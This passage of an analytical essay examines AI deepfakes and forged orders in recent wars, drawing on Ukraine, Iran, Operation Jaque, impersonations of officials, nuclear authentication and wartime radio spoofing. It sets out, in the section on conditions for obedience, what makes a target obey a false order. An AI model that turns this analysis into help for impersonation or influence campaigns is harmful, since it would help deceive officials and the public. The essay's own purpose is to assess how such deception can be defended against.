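These videos may mostly deceive Russians. ISW's Daniel Mealie thinks individual units make them on their own initiative, though he also sees them as part of a wider campaign to make Russian victory look inevitable. According to the Financial Times' sources, commanders are under pressure to report gains, and their claims pass from colonel to general and on to Putin. Staffs then order troops to advance from positions they do not hold. If that account is right, false reports have changed Russia's own military decisions and hurt Russia.

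Officers exaggerated to their superiors long before AI existed, and the sources do not establish that a video, rather than a written report, convinced anyone in Moscow. However, ISW said in early December that Russia had reportedly dismissed a regiment commander for presenting AI-altered videos as evidence of advances that never happened, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian regiment commander reportedly fired for using AI to fake battlefield gains* (2026). This suggests that at least one officer used such videos to deceive his superiors, who eventually noticed.

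The clips keep appearing even though outsiders repeatedly expose them. Katola (2026), in *Russian forces keep faking sweeping advances with AI*, describes a mid-November clip claiming an artillery strike in Druzhkivka by a Russian corps that ISW had already linked to suspected fakes.

### AI footage in the Iran wars

In the 12-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, the three most-viewed fake videos drew more than 100 million views in total, according to *When Deepfakes Become Doctrine*, a Cipher Brief opinion article that collects counts from several monitoring groups. The European Digital Media Observatory called the war the first AI war because generative AI produced more of the misinformation than older methods did. Iranian accounts also used an older method, reposting battle footage from other conflicts.

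The volume was larger after the United States and Israel began striking Iran in late February 2026. The New York Times counted more than 110 different pro-Iranian deepfakes in two weeks. Cyabra, a company that tracks fake accounts, counted more than 145 million views of Iranian-linked disinformation in under two weeks, though some of it may not have been AI-made. Much of the material showed military equipment, such as missiles hitting the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln or captured American fighter jets on parade in Tehran.

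The newspaper Tehran Times published what seemed to be a satellite image of a damaged American radar base in Qatar. BBC Verify, the broadcaster's fact-checking team, found that someone had used Google's AI tools to alter a genuine satellite image of a different place. Other people produced fake forensic analyses to pass off real news photographs as AI-made. One such analysis drew over 600,000 views.

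These numbers are a poor guide to influence. Cyabra also found tens of thousands of fake accounts posting identical AI material at coordinated times, so the operators probably supplied some of the views themselves. *Deepfakes on the Front Lines* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, attributes most of the videos to networks linked to the Iranian government. But in March the platform X threatened to cut off advertising income for 90 days from users who posted unlabelled AI war videos, which suggests that some people posted them for money rather than for Tehran. Neither Cyabra nor the FDD brief offers evidence that the fakes changed a government's decision or the course of the fighting.

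### The public and the analysts

A viewer far from the war usually sees a clip on its own, with no way to visit the site or compare the clip with other sources, and so judges it largely by how it looks and by their own opinions about the war. Intelligence analysts can match buildings and shadows to a map, check the date against other pictures and ask who posted the clip first. Armed forces also know some facts directly. The US Navy knew whether its carrier had been hit, whatever appeared on TikTok, and the defenders of Dobropillya knew who held their street.

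Fakes still create other problems for analysts. Meier distinguishes images produced by a sensor, such as reconnaissance photographs, from images meant to influence people. The altered picture of the radar base was propaganda that looked like sensor output. It could not fool the Americans about their own base, but it might mislead a government or news organisation that has no satellites and relies on published imagery. Each fake also takes time to check. The counter-intelligence official who spoke to Defense One expects every source of information to become increasingly suspect, which would slow analysts down even when a source is good.

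Jackson and colleagues expect deepfakes, fake news and propaganda to matter less than most people first assumed, and attacks on data and machines to matter more. An enemy might, for example, plant corrupted examples in the data used to train a military's software. An analyst could question a strange video but may never see the individual records behind a computer's summary. The forecast comes from officers who described themselves as non-specialists, but Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, said in 2026 that the Pentagon was working to protect its data from attacks by AI agents.

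### The odds that a message is genuine

An example helps explain how better fakes should change what people believe. Suppose an officer receives a video in which the president orders a withdrawal. Across 100,000 comparable occasions, the president really sends such an order on 100, and an enemy fakes one on 1,000. About 90% of the genuine orders look fully convincing, because a few arrive garbled or in bad light, compared with only 1% of the fakes.

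The officer who holds a convincing order could therefore be looking at one of 90 genuine ones or one of 10 fakes. The odds are 9 to 1 that it is real. In general, by Bayes' rule:

odds that a message is genuine = (chance the leader sends it ÷ chance an enemy fakes it) × (chance a genuine one looks this convincing ÷ chance a fake does)

With these numbers, the first bracket is 0.001 ÷ 0.01, or 0.1, and the second is 0.9 ÷ 0.01, or 90. Multiplying them gives 9.

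If the fakes improve until 90% of them look fully convincing, the officer's order could be one of 90 genuine ones or one of 900 fakes, and the odds that it is genuine become 1 to 10. The president is as likely as before to order a withdrawal, and the enemy tries to fake one just as often. But the second bracket has fallen from 90 to 1, so the look of the message no longer helps the officer judge whether it is genuine.

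Measured values of the second bracket are already much closer to 1 than to 90. The value is about 1.02 (76.0 ÷ 74.8) for the hardest generator in the test by Shykula and colleagues, about 1.6 for all their generators together, and about 2.2 for the voices in Müller and Choong's game. If Müller and Choong's software is equally accurate on real and fake speech, the value for its verdict is about 17. The officer in this example would then have odds of less than 2 to 1 in favour of a genuine order, so neither careful listening nor a detector would restore the odds to 9 to 1.

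When an officer can't tell from a message's appearance whether it is fake, the officer has to judge it by how likely it was before it arrived. Suppose the real commander sends a routine order to move a supply point on 1 occasion in 5. Even if an enemy fakes that order perfectly on 1 occasion in 100, the odds are 20 to 1 that it is genuine. The officer is right to obey, but will occasionally be fooled. A clever enemy would therefore fake the supply order rather than the surrender, which is another application of Magruder's principle.

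Generative AI also makes genuine surprises hard to believe. A real ceasefire, sudden retreat or president's resignation starts with a low prior probability, and a clear video no longer raises it. An officer who rejects the withdrawal order when the odds that it is genuine are 1 to 10 is reasoning correctly, but in the 90 cases where the order is real, the troops stay where they should not. To get back to odds of 9 to 1, the officer needs other evidence that is 90 times likelier if the order is genuine than if it is fake, such as confirmation through a channel the enemy rarely controls.

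The number of fakes matters as well as their quality. If the enemy fakes withdrawal orders ten times as often, the odds that an order is genuine fall from 1:10 to 1:100. If it fakes them on only 1 occasion in 100,000, the odds are 100:1 in favour of a genuine order, even if the fakes are perfect. Flooding people with fakes therefore helps a deceiver who only wants them to doubt real orders, but it hinders one who wants them to believe a particular fake.

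Nobody knows the true values in the first bracket, and an enemy can change them deliberately. An officer also cannot decide what to do from the odds alone, because some mistakes do more harm than others. The officer might reasonably take cover on a warning that is probably false, and still refuse to blow up a bridge on an order that is probably real.

### Does AI transform deception?

Byman and colleagues think AI will make wartime disinformation much more powerful, because almost any side in a conflict can now produce realistic video, audio and text of the other side's leaders. They concede that such tactics "can and often will fail", but expect intelligence services to use them anyway. Admiral Bradley told a conference in Honolulu that fakes are undermining leaders' confidence in digital information, and that this will make it harder for the United States to unite its efforts against an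 adversary. His staff had played pranks on him with AI, and he said anyone outside the "inside crew" probably could not have told the difference.

Gavin Wilde, who worked on Russia at the US National Security Council in 2018 and 2019, puts less weight on the technology. In *Pyrite or Panic?*, Wilde (2025) accepts that deepfakes are now easier to make and harder to tell from real recordings, but he looks more to institutions than to digital tools for a remedy. In a podcast, *Rethinking Deepfake Response with Gavin Wilde* (Sherman, Wilde and Patja, 2025), he placed the problem within the centuries-long history of fakery and discussed what deepfakes did and did not do in the 2024 elections.

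On that view, realism was never the main obstacle to deception. Meier's report includes a photograph of Australian soldiers at Passchendaele in 1917 with a doctored sky, and a picture of British troops in a German trench that the photographer may have staged. Forgers could already make convincing images a century ago. People were protected by knowing who had taken a picture, who would vouch for it and whether it fitted everything else they knew. AI does not remove those protections, provided that someone maintains them.

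Events in Ukraine so far support Wilde more than Byman on whether fake videos would make defenders flee. In 2023 Byman and colleagues imagined a fake video of enemy soldiers raising a flag in a captured city, which could make the defenders think their position hopeless and flee. Russian units have since made several similar videos, but the defenders of Dobropillya, who had better evidence than a video, stayed. Bradley's anecdote also fits Wilde's view better than his own, because the people who could tell that the pranks were fake knew the background.

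But institutions help only people who have time to consult them. The two sides disagree largely because they picture different recipients. A general staff with satellites, liaison officers and several hours doesn't have to judge a video by how it looks, so AI changes rather little for it. A duty officer who gets a phone call at night may have only the caller's familiar voice to judge by. If his army has always accepted a familiar voice as proof of identity, the main obstacle to deceiving him was imitating that voice convincingly, and AI has largely removed it.

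## False orders to commanders and officials

A false order sent privately has to convince only one person, and nobody else gets a chance to object before that person acts. The best-documented modern success is Operation Jaque of July 2008, in which the Colombian army, without using AI, sent a guerrilla unit a false order to hand over its hostages, and the unit obeyed.

### Operation Jaque

The Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC), then the country's largest rebel group, had held some of its hostages in the jungle for ten years. Earlier rescues had failed because guards shot their captives when military helicopters approached (Forero, *Colombian Officials Recount Rescue Plan*, 2008). The army therefore needed the guards themselves to hand over the hostages.

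*Operación JAQUE* (Briscoe and Kulich, 2018) reconstructs the operation from interviews with the Colombians who ran it. Army code-breakers had listened to FARC radio traffic for months and could break each new code within days. In December 2007 a sergeant suggested giving orders as well as listening. The first test, some months later, was a coded question to Gerardo Aguilar, known as César, whose unit held the most valuable hostages. The army jammed the radio operator of his superior, Mono Jojoy, and, posing as her, asked, "How is the cargo?" César's operator answered, "Fine." César soon answered two more queries.

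The army then placed itself between the two commanders on the radio. It needed women who sounded like the commanders' radio operators. None of its own operators did, but two civilian secretaries had the right voices. After a ten-day course, the secretaries worked from a primitive camp with the same radios and background insect noise as the FARC. One spoke to César as Mono Jojoy's operator, and the other spoke to Mono Jojoy as César's.

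Mono Jojoy and his operator did challenge the voice at the other end when contact resumed after the jamming. Bad weather and irregular schedules made long silences normal, so the army had up to 24 hours to find each answer. Its other listening teams got the answers by questioning FARC operators. The challenge failed because it went out over a link the army already controlled.

A courier or a meeting could have exposed the ruse, but the two commanders had not met for more than three years, and the FARC kept its radio messages short for fear of eavesdroppers. Sergio Jaramillo, the deputy defence minister, told Forero that the idea was "how to get a message to them that they could not verify". In an early Associated Press report, carried in 6abc's *Video shows duped rebels, elated hostages*, the armed forces chief instead said that César had been out of radio contact and relied mainly on couriers.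 Briscoe and Kulich's account is later and much more detailed, and in July 2008 the army still had reason to hide how it had used the radio.

The order told César to gather the hostages and fly with them in a relief organisation's helicopter to meet Alfonso Cano, the FARC's new leader. He had reason to find this normal, because Venezuela had collected hostages from the FARC in white helicopters earlier that year. The army copied the conditions for those handovers, including a bonfire to show the wind direction and white T-shirts for the hostages. It also hired an actor to coach the rescue team, whose members posed as aid workers and a television crew. One of them wore the Red Cross emblem, and Human Rights Watch (2008) called for an independent investigation.

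When the helicopter arrived on 2 July, the crew saw no bonfire and no white T-shirts, and could not reach the guerrillas by radio. The team leader landed anyway. César was flattered and filmed for 23 minutes before he boarded with his bodyguard and 15 hostages, and the team overpowered both guerrillas in the air without a shot being fired. Swiss radio reported that Colombia had paid $20 million for the hostages. Colombian officials and the freed politician Ingrid Betancourt rejected this, and Colombia later extradited César to the United States, which seems unlikely if it had bribed him.

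A voice clone would have saved the army from searching for two secretaries, but the army would still have had to break the codes, jam the real operators and answer the guerrillas' questions.

### The bunker in Tehran

In the first hours of its war with Iran, on 13 June 2025, Israel killed Amir Ali Hajizadeh, commander of the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force, which controlled most of Iran's ballistic missiles. He was in a bunker with several of his senior officers. Some accounts say a fake summons brought them there, while others give a different reason for the meeting.

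The claim of a ruse surfaced the same day, when an Israeli security official told Fox News that Israel had influenced the commanders' behaviour and that "we knew how to keep them there", according to Ynetnews' *'We knew they would meet'*. Four days later The JC (2025) quoted Amit Segal, an Israeli television commentator, as saying that Israel had faked a phone call to 20 senior officers. Its other sources described falsified communications on Iranian channels, starting days before the strike. ProPublica, which interviewed ten present and former Israeli intelligence officials, instead reports that Israel sent a fake message early in the air attack.

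Iran International, an opposition-linked outlet, also reported a fake call so convincing that the commanders agreed to attend. But the report is inconsistent on details, at least as retold in Ynetnews' *Israel used DNA, fake phone calls*, which dates the killing of another general both to four days after 13 June and to 27 June.

In other accounts, the commanders gathered for their own reasons. Iran International's *Israeli covert ops and airstrikes crippled Iran's ability to respond swiftly* summarises an Axios report that they met to coordinate a response to the expected attack, and that Israel knew their emergency protocol and the bunker's location. The New York Times' *Targeting Iran's leaders, Israel found a weak link* says Hajizadeh assembled his team to monitor intelligence about possible strikes. Iranian officials told Fassihi, in *A miscalculation by Iran led to Israeli strikes' extensive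 toll, officials say*, that their side had ignored planned precautions. According to Iran International (2025), these included a directive not to gather in one place.

A Wall Street Journal account reprinted by To Vima, which draws on 18 current and former Israeli and American security officials, is the hardest to reconcile with a ruse. In this account, Israeli generals saw the Iranian air force leaders suddenly start to move as the jets approached and feared the plan had failed. To their amazement, the Iranians then gathered in one place. Generals who had arranged the meeting should not have been so surprised, unless the intelligence services had kept the ruse from them or nobody had expected it to work.

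Israel also bombed a meeting it had not arranged. According to The New York Times, it found a secret session of Iran's Supreme National Security Council on 16 June by tracking the bodyguards' phones.

Each account may be partly true. If Israel sent its message after the attack began, it may have told the commanders to do what their protocol already required. That would fit Magruder's principle very closely, and it would be nearly impossible to say whether the commanders would have met without the message.

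None of these accounts says that AI produced the call or message. Euronews (2025) reports that Israel used AI to sift the data it had collected, and Iran International mentions AI only for tracking the other general. A convincing call might have used a cloned voice, but a human mimic could also have made it, and a text message would not have required imitating a voice.

Even the death toll is uncertain. ProPublica says the strike on the bunker killed twenty people, while the Guards confirmed the deaths of Hajizadeh and seven other members of his force, according to Iran International's *Seven senior IRGC aerospace commanders killed in Israeli strikes, IRGC says* (2025). The account of the ruse comes largely from Israeli sources, who may have had reasons to advertise it. David Barnea, the former head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, has since said the agency deliberately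 publicised its operations in Iran to overwhelm the security forces with arrests, according to Ynetnews' *Ex-Mossad chief reveals how Israel protected agents in Iran* (2026). A story about a fake summons could be similarly useful, because it gives Iranian officers a reason to distrust real ones.

### Conditions for obedience

Operation Jaque, and the bunker strike if the Israeli accounts are right, suggest that people obey a false order when they expect to hear from the sender, find the request normal, and receive it over a channel that carries real orders. They also have little time to check it, or think that checking would be dangerous or improper. The act is hard to undo, so finding out later doesn't help.

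A deceiver does not need to rush the target if he controls the replies to any check. César had weeks to ask questions, but the army was supplying the answers. Without that control, the deceiver has to keep the target from checking at all, usually by claiming urgency and demanding secrecy.

People are probably more careful about obeying an order that can't be undone, but if they do obey it, discovering the deception afterwards does little good. The Colombians got around César's caution by asking for small things first. He answered a question, then moved his prisoners, and only the last step, putting them on the helicopter, was irreversible.

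### Impersonated officials

In September 2024 the office of Senator Ben Cardin, who chaired the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee, received an email that seemed to come from Dmytro Kuleba, until recently Ukraine's foreign minister. This led to a video call with someone who looked and sounded like Kuleba. The caller asked politically charged questions about the coming American election and pressed Cardin to say whether he supported firing long-range missiles into Russia. Cardin and his staff grew suspicious because the questions were out of character for Kuleba. He ended the call and alerted the State Department, which confirmed that the caller was not Kuleba. No harm has come to light. The caller may have wanted an answer to quote publicly.

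The impostor's likeness to Kuleba got him into the conversation, but his request gave him away. Kuleba had left office about two weeks earlier, so checking why a former minister was calling might have stopped the impostor sooner.

In June 2025 someone used AI to imitate the voice and writing style of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state. According to a State Department cable that became public in July, the impostor contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. The impostor used an account on the messaging app Signal with a State Department email address as its display name, and left voicemails for at least two of the people. The department thought the aim was probably to get access to information or accounts. Officials described the attempts as unsuccessful and not very sophisticated. Rubio said that foreign ministers had been calling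 the department since his first days in office to ask whether he had really texted them. Those calls were out-of-band checks, which verify a message through a second, independent channel.

The approach to Rubio's contacts resembled a wider campaign. In May 2025, according to Avatier's *Deepfake voice*, the FBI warned that people posing as senior American officials were sending texts and AI-generated voice messages to build rapport before trying to get into personal accounts. This tactic is closer to Jaque's "How is the cargo?" than to an order, because the impostor asks for almost nothing at first. A stolen account would give the impostor a trusted channel for the next message.

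In early 2025, fraudsters called wealthy Italians using what sounded like the voice of the defence minister, Guido Crosetto. They asked for money to free Italian journalists held in the Middle East and promised that the Bank of Italy would repay it. The story was plausible because Italy had recently brought home a journalist imprisoned by Iran, and governments tend to keep ransoms secret. Massimo Moratti, a former owner of the football club Inter Milan, sent nearly €1 million, which police later found in a Dutch account and froze.

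| Recipient | Was the request plausible? | Was the channel a usual one? | What stood in the way of checking? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| César, 2008 | Yes, like the Venezuelan handovers | Yes | The army answered his side's questions | Handed over 15 hostages |
| Iranian commanders, 2025, on the Israeli accounts | Yes, an attack was expected or under way | Reportedly | Very little time | Met in the bunker |
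| Moratti, 2025 | Fairly, after a recent case | No, an unexpected call | Apparent state secrecy | Sent nearly €1 million |
| Cardin, 2024 | The call was, the questions were not | Partly, a video call set up by email | Nothing | Hung up and reported it |
| Rubio's contacts, 2025 | Little is public | No, an unfamiliar Signal account | Nothing | No known loss |

The table has too few cases to show more than a possible pattern, and it is biased because a successful impersonation of a minister may stay secret or go unnoticed. In these cases, being free to make a phone call distinguishes the recipients who escaped from the others better than the quality of the fake does. Cardin saw a moving, talking likeness and was not fooled for long, whereas César's side was fooled by a similar voice on a crackling radio.

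### The NATO experiment

All of these impostors posed as someone the recipient knew. An experiment in late 2025 instead tested whether a fake news video could influence military planners who had better information in front of them. Rauschenbach's *Reality Defender Joins NATO's Cognitive Warfare Experimentation* describes the experiment. Her company, which sells deepfake detection software, made the fakes for an exercise with two NATO bodies, Allied Command Transformation and the Communications and Information Agency.

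In an experiment, experienced war planners worked through a fictional crisis using detailed, verified reports that there was no imminent threat, along with misleading AI analysis and a fabricated news video. According to Rauschenbach, the planners repeatedly ignored the accurate reports in favour of the video and ordered military action in the fictional region. She concludes that the experiment proved even the most skilled officers are vulnerable, and that they urgently need automated detection.

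The result is plausible, but the published account can't support that conclusion. Rauschenbach does not say how many planners took part, how many chose to act or what action they ordered, and she mentions no control group that saw the same reports without the video. People in a war game expect a war, and if half the planners would have acted on the written reports alone, the video may have had very little effect. The misleading AI analysis is another possible cause. Reality Defender also profits if armies conclude that they need its product. Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military's deepfake weakness* repeats the company's account and adds no figures. Figures from NATO would be much better evidence.

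Even if the effect is real, detection software may not be the best remedy. The planners already had the information they needed to reject the video. A rule against ordering an attack based on a news clip that contradicts verified intelligence would have protected them, whether or not a detector caught the fake.

### Nuclear command

A nuclear launch order is among the hardest orders to forge, though a forgery would have the worst consequences. In the United States, only the president can order a launch. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, described the procedure. An officer in the Pentagon's command centre reads out a short challenge code, and the president replies with the matching code from a card. The command centre then sends the crews a brief encrypted message containing authentication codes and the codes that unlock the missiles. Crew members check the authentication codes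 against sealed ones in their safe. For land-based missiles, two officers must act together, and a second crew must do the same before any missile launches.

Even a perfect clone of the president's voice would fail at the first step without the code, because the officer checks for it. A forger who sent orders directly to the crews instead would need the current codes, the right format and access to the military's own network. Unlike Cardin or César, the crews don't have to judge whether a request is in character. This protection depends on keeping the codes secret. The FARC also used codes, but it lost its hostages because the army had broken those codes.

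But the codes only show that the order came from the president. A president deceived by a fake warning (false evidence that missiles are on their way) or fake context (false evidence that an enemy is about to attack) could give a genuine order, and it would pass every later check.

Faking a warning convincingly is also difficult, because American officers look for confirmation from both satellites and radar, which a video on social media does not affect. On 9 November 1979 the computers at the North American air defence command displayed a massive Soviet attack after someone loaded a training scenario into them. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found nothing and stood down within minutes.

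Fake context can change how leaders read a warning, and creating it requires no access to military systems. The rule for the odds that a message is genuine applies here too. If leaders put the odds of an attack at a given moment at 1 to 100,000, and an alarm is 1,000 times more likely during a real attack than at other times, the odds after an alarm are 1 to 100, and they should wait. If a week of convincing fakes has persuaded them that the odds were already 1 to 100, the same alarm raises the odds to 10 to 1. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a fake that doesn't mention a launch could be dangerous simply by circulating when an ordinary false alarm occurred.

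Leaders warned of a missile attack have less time than César had to answer a radio message. A missile fired from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a submarine offshore takes less. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs that a president would have six minutes to decide how to respond. When Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly sent a missile alert in January 2018, it took 38 minutes to send a correction to people's phones, longer than a missile would have taken to arrive.

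Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear security specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, made this argument in *Foreign Affairs* in December 2025, writing that in the worst case a deepfake could convince the leader of a nuclear power that an enemy's first strike was under way. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but that safeguard does not help when a fake deceives the person making the decision. Admiral Bradley has also warned that AI-enabled deception raises the chance of a large conflict, according to Defense One, though he was not talking specifically about nuclear weapons.

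Nobody has shown that a fake has ever brought a nuclear power close to launching. The nearest public example came in December 2016, when Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, responded on Twitter to an invented news story in which an Israeli official threatened to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Asif reminded Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel said the story was false, and nothing further happened. Asif had believed plain text on an obscure website, but he had only posted a message, and the two governments had plenty of time to clear up the mistake.

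It is also unclear who would want to send such a fake. A nuclear power has little to gain from convincing its rival that it is about to attack. More likely senders are a third party that wants two enemies to fight, or a government that means only to frighten its opponent and misjudges the effect. The harm a fake could do depends largely on whether the target can safely wait before responding. The United States can, at least in principle, because its submarines would survive a first strike and could retaliate later. Missiles fired between India and Pakistan would arrive within minutes, so a leader there who feared losing the country's weapons on the ground would have much less time to find out that a video was fake.

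## False public statements by leaders

A public fake should be easier to defeat than a false order sent privately, because it also reaches the targets' officers and neighbours, journalists, and the real leader, any of whom may object within minutes. Most documented public fakes do seem to have failed. The main exception is a speech that hackers falsely attributed to the emir of Qatar in 2017, without using AI. Qatar says it denied the speech within 45 minutes, but four governments went on to blockade the country.

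### British announcers on German frequencies

In the last weeks of the Second World War, British announcers impersonated German state radio and gave German civilians false instructions. They used Aspidistra, a 600-kilowatt transmitter in Sussex, when most transmitters had between 25 and 150 kilowatts. Its operators could also change frequency in a fraction of a second, which normally took several hours, according to *Aspidistra*, a history by FCDO Services, the British government body whose predecessor set up the transmitter.

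The quick retuning mattered because German stations in the path of Allied bombers went silent so that the crews could not navigate by their signals. Other stations on the same network carried on with the programme. When a station shut down, Aspidistra took over its frequency and relayed the programme from one that was still on the air, so listeners noticed no break. Then the British announcers cut in. Sefton Delmer, a former Berlin correspondent who ran this propaganda, received the bombers' flight plans in advance. Mettelet (2008), in *Sefton Delmer*, estimates that each raid gave him about 45 minutes.

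According to Bob Rowen's history for NYMAS, the New York Military Affairs Symposium, the announcers broke into the Berlin and Hamburg frequencies on 30 March 1945 to warn that the Allies were making false telephone calls. They told listeners not to act on any instruction received by phone until they had called the supposed sender back. Such an out-of-band check is normally good advice, but Germany's phone network was half wrecked, and checking every order would have delayed the real ones and overloaded the lines further. On 8 April the announcers warned of forged banknotes, and the next evening they urged people to move to seven zones in central and southern Germany that Allied bombers would supposedly spare.

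*Sefton Delmer* (2019), an admiring online profile, says the effort to get German civilians moving began with Churchill. He had read that Allied stations were telling Germans to stay where they were, and he wanted them on the roads, blocking their own army's retreat. Delmer had also proposed taking over a station and announcing a ceasefire, but his superiors refused.

German stations responded by repeatedly warning listeners that the enemy was broadcasting false instructions on their frequencies, and that what followed was the official announcement. The British then began their own false announcements with the same warning. Listeners could not tell the two apart, because the German warning used the same channel as the fakes and the British could copy everything in it. The Germans had already faced this problem with their night fighters. When they switched to female ground controllers to foil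 British impersonators, the British put German-speaking women on the air.

It is much harder to tell what German civilians did. The profile calls the operation a pushover and says Goebbels gave up the contest, but it tells the story from Delmer's side. British officials planned surveys for May 1945 and then dropped them, and the scripts and recordings did not survive the end of the war. NYMAS quotes a Nazi party official who wrote on 29 March that enemy announcements in German were helping to finish off the army's fighting spirit. But he wrote a day before the telephone warning and eleven days before the evacuation messages, and he put most of the blame on the military situation. Crowds were fleeing the front lines that April anyway, so even an exact count of refugees would not show how many fled because of Aspidistra. Mettelet also considers the results of such propaganda extremely difficult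 to quantify, and notes that Delmer thought a single operation rarely achieved much.

### The Zelensky surrender video

On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, hackers broke into the Ukrainian television channel Ukraine 24. They changed the news ticker to show messages, supposedly from Zelensky, urging Ukrainians to give up their weapons and claiming that he had fled Kyiv. They also placed a still from a fake video of him on the channel's website, according to WIRED's *A Zelensky Deepfake Was Quickly Defeated. The Next One Might Not Be* (2022). The video ran for about a minute, Michigan Public (2022) reported. It shows a strangely motionless Zelensky saying there is no tomorrow, at least not for him, and advising soldiers to lay down their arms and return to their families.

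The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, which tracks disinformation, reported in its *Russian War Report* (2022) that a pro-Kremlin Telegram channel had posted a copy of the video with metadata giving a creation time only two hours before the upload. Users of VKontakte, a Russian social network, then shared both the ticker messages and the video.

Minutes after Ukraine 24 announced the hack, Zelensky posted his own video calling the fake a childish provocation. He also advised Russian soldiers to lay down their weapons and go home, according to *Volodymyr Zelenskyy slams 'childish' viral deepfake* (Hetzner and Kahn, 2022). Facebook and YouTube removed the deepfake, and Twitter took down copies that broke its rules.

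Ukrainians mostly made fun of the video. DFRLab's *AI tools usage for disinformation in the war in Ukraine* (2024) reports that pro-Kremlin Telegram channels soon admitted it was fake but boasted that it had still persuaded some Ukrainian troops to surrender. Nobody has publicly identified a soldier or unit that did so, and the channels had an obvious reason to claim success. It also remains unclear who made the video. If the aim was to test how Ukraine and the platforms would react, rather than to end the war, the operation may have taught its makers something for little effort.

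### Putin's faked emergency

On 5 June 2023, hackers broadcast a fake address by Vladimir Putin in Russian regions near Ukraine. A voice like his announced that Ukrainian troops had invaded the Kursk, Belgorod and Bryansk regions, told residents to evacuate deeper into Russia and declared a full mobilisation. The Moscow Times' *Radio Waves Air Fake Putin 'State of Emergency' Address* (2023) reports that radio stations in the Belgorod, Voronezh and Rostov regions carried the address. Semafor's *Putin deep fake broadcast in parts of Russia declares martial law* reports that a video version also briefly appeared on television in border cities.

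The script was more skilful than the one for Zelensky. The fake Putin addressed Russians as "brothers and sisters" and said the invasion began at four in the morning, according to Bloomberg's *Hackers Faked Putin TV Speech of Attack on Russia, Kremlin Says*. Stalin used the same greeting in his first radio speech after the German invasion of 1941, which Russians traditionally date to the same hour. Recent events also made the message plausible. Ukraine was beginning its counter-offensive, and people had left some areas near the border in the preceding days, as the German broadcaster DW noted. Russia had also ordered a real partial mobilisation nine months earlier.

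Belgorod's regional centre called the message a deepfake intended to spread panic, and Voronezh authorities told residents there was no cause for concern, according to Kyiv Post. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, also called it fake, but not until hours after the broadcast, according to RFE/RL. His response was much slower than Zelensky's, and Putin did not appear in person to rebut the message.

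Even so, the address seems to have had little effect. When Russia ordered a real mobilisation in September 2022, large numbers of men rushed for the borders, causing long queues and selling out flights. No comparable rush followed the fake order, which is fairly good evidence that few men believed it for long. The effect of the evacuation order is harder to judge, because a family that left Belgorod on 5 June may have believed the broadcast or may have been fleeing the shelling.

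### Ukrainian officials who seemed to want peace

Later fakes of Ukrainian leaders have mostly exploited existing divisions. In November 2023, pro-Kremlin sources released three videos in which General Valerii Zaluzhnyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, appeared to accuse Zelensky of killing Zaluzhnyi's aide and to warn that he himself might be next. The aide had died that month when a grenade among his birthday presents exploded, and there was real tension between Zaluzhnyi and Zelensky. DFRLab found awkward gestures and facial expressions in the videos but considered them a clear advance on the earlier Zelensky fake.

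Another deepfake showed Rostyslav Shurma, a former official in Zelensky's office, arguing for peace on Russia's terms. Detector Media, a Ukrainian media watchdog, noticed that his expressions did not match his voice and that Russian phrases repeatedly appeared in his Ukrainian. It thought the makers wanted to suggest that even officials were ready to give in.

In August 2026 pro-Kremlin Telegram channels circulated AI-generated clips of two Ukrainian lawmakers who seemed to call for surrender and peace talks. In *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026), the website gen-ai.news reports that NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, counted about 130,000 views in two weeks. That is a small audience for a country of tens of millions at war, though the article treats it as sizable. The three most-viewed fakes of the 12-day war between Israel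 and Iran drew more than 100 million views. Many of the clips' viewers were probably Russians or readers who already agreed with the channels. It is unclear how soon the lawmakers denied the clips, or whether the clips changed anyone's mind.

A lawmaker cannot order anyone to surrender, so these clips could hardly work as false orders. They appeared when Ukrainian politics was unusually tense. Zelensky had dismissed his popular defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, which set off street protests, and Fedorov later called for wartime elections. In *Russian disinformation tests its Ukraine election playbook* (Fornusek, 2026), the political scientist Alyona Hurkivska argues that Russian disinformation aims less to convince people of a particular claim than to undermine their trust in politicians and institutions. Russian propaganda about the protests fits this description because it portrayed them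 both as a Western-run farce and as proof that support for the war was collapsing.

Loss of trust is a plausible aim, but a claim that the fakes achieved it is very hard to disprove, because an analyst can take any sign of division as evidence that they are working. If trust fell after the clips, the dismissal and the protests would explain the drop at least as well.

### Why the Zelensky fake failed

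Commentators have offered four main explanations, all reasonable, for why the surrender video failed. First, the fake was crude, with a head that did not fit its body and a voice unlike Zelensky's. Second, Ukraine's Center for Strategic Communication had warned on 2 March, two weeks before the video appeared, that a deepfake of Zelensky surrendering might be coming, and military intelligence had released a video on the same subject. Third, the message was implausible, because Zelensky had stayed in Kyiv and filmed himself there. On 26 February he had recorded a message outside his office to deny rumours that he had told the army to lay down its arms. Finally, he was alive, free and able to reach millions of people in minutes.

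SWP's *Deepfakes* (2023), from a German foreign-policy research institute, credits several of these factors together, along with a largely stable internet connection. All four were present on the same day, so the case does not show how much each contributed. Nobody knows how Ukrainians would have reacted to a perfect fake without any warning. The public mockery does not settle this, because people who laughed at the picture might also have laughed at a good one, since they did not believe Zelensky would surrender.

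Reactions in Russia help a little to separate the explanations. DFRLab found some commenters there who guessed that Zelensky had really posted the video in desperation and then changed his mind. They had the same crude video and quick denial as the Ukrainians, but still did not conclude that it was fake. Their expectations are the most likely reason, since Russian state media had been telling them for weeks that Ukraine was collapsing. But they had also probably paid less attention to Ukraine's warnings and were less familiar with Zelensky's voice. They were only a few commenters, and some may have been propagandists.

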